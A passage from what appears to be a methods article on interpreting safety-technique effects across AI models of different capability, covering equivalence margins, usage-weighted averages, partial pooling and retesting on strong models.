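| 3 | −5 (−8.9 to −1.1) | −4.8 (−6.6 to −3.0) |
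| 4 | +1 (−2.9 to +4.9) | +0.6 (−1.5 to +2.7) |
| 5 | +6 (+2.1 to +9.9) | +6.0 (+3.0 to +9.0) |

The fitted line gives narrower intervals because it uses data from all five models, but those intervals are valid only if the true effects follow a straight line.

The nonsignificant result at capability 4 doesn't show that the technique has no effect there. To claim that it has no meaningful effect, a researcher has to choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter and show that the 90% interval lies entirely within that distance of zero. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference likely to change a decision about deployment. The interval here runs from −2.3 to +4.3, so the technique might still help or harm by more than 2 points. Even if the measured effect were exactly zero, ruling out effects that large would take about 2,700 prompts in each condition.

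A pooled effect can pass this test even when it combines larger effects in opposite directions. In the scaffold study, adding a second agent to criticise the model's answers lowered overall safety by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of 2. But it lowered the score on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised the score for avoiding common misconceptions by 4.1.

### Choose the estimate that fits the decision

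A developer who knows which model will use the technique needs the estimate for that model or its capability level, not an average. At capability 5, the developer should leave the technique off. A model at 4.5 has no result of its own, but the line gives +3.3 points (interval 0.7 to 5.9), which is also a reason not to use it. A model at 6 is outside the tested range and needs its own test.

If one decision covers several models, the average should weight each model by its share of use. Suppose that 10% of a company's traffic goes to the model at capability 3, 30% to the one at 4 and 60% to the one at 5. The reweighted effect is

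0.1 × (−5) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = +3.4 points

with an interval of 0.7 to 6.1. The same data that gave a benefit of 4.8 points in the study predict a harm of 3.4 points in use. If the company can switch the technique on for the weakest of the three alone, it avoids the harm and gets a benefit of 0.5 points across all its traffic.

Software can average results without showing the analyst how it weights them. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Counting all correct answers together gives an overall score of about 78%, while their multilevel model gives one midway between the coding and reasoning scores. Neither overall score is right for a user who mostly wants help with coding.

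### When to pool, and when to test again

Pooling is often the better choice if each capability level has very little data. When the true effects differ by less than the typical chance error (τ < s), the pooled effect is, on average, closer to a group's true effect than the group's own result is. Suppose that a technique lowers bad behaviour by 5 points in all of ten models, and each result has a standard error of 5 points. There is an 82% chance that at least one model will seem to get worse, so a researcher who took every such result seriously would abandon good techniques.

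When data are sparse, researchers can reasonably report the pooled or partly pooled effect as the main result, provided they say that they could not tell whether the effect depends on capability. They should still give the separate results so that later researchers can combine them with their own.

The strongest models should be an exception, because developers will probably want to use the technique on models at least that strong. Suppose a study includes only one strong model, and the technique's estimated effect on it is +6 with a standard error of 8. The 95% interval runs from about −10 to +22, so the result is not significant, but it doesn't rule out serious harm. Another test would use some resources unnecessarily if the harm isn't real, but ignoring real harm could make a widely used model worse.

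The developer should therefore test the technique again before using it on strong models, with new prompts, new training runs if the technique involves training, and if possible a strong model from another family. The developer should judge the technique by the new results alone, because a result that drew attention for being alarming is likely to be exaggerated. Until the new results are available, the developer has no basis for calling the technique safe or harmful for strong models.
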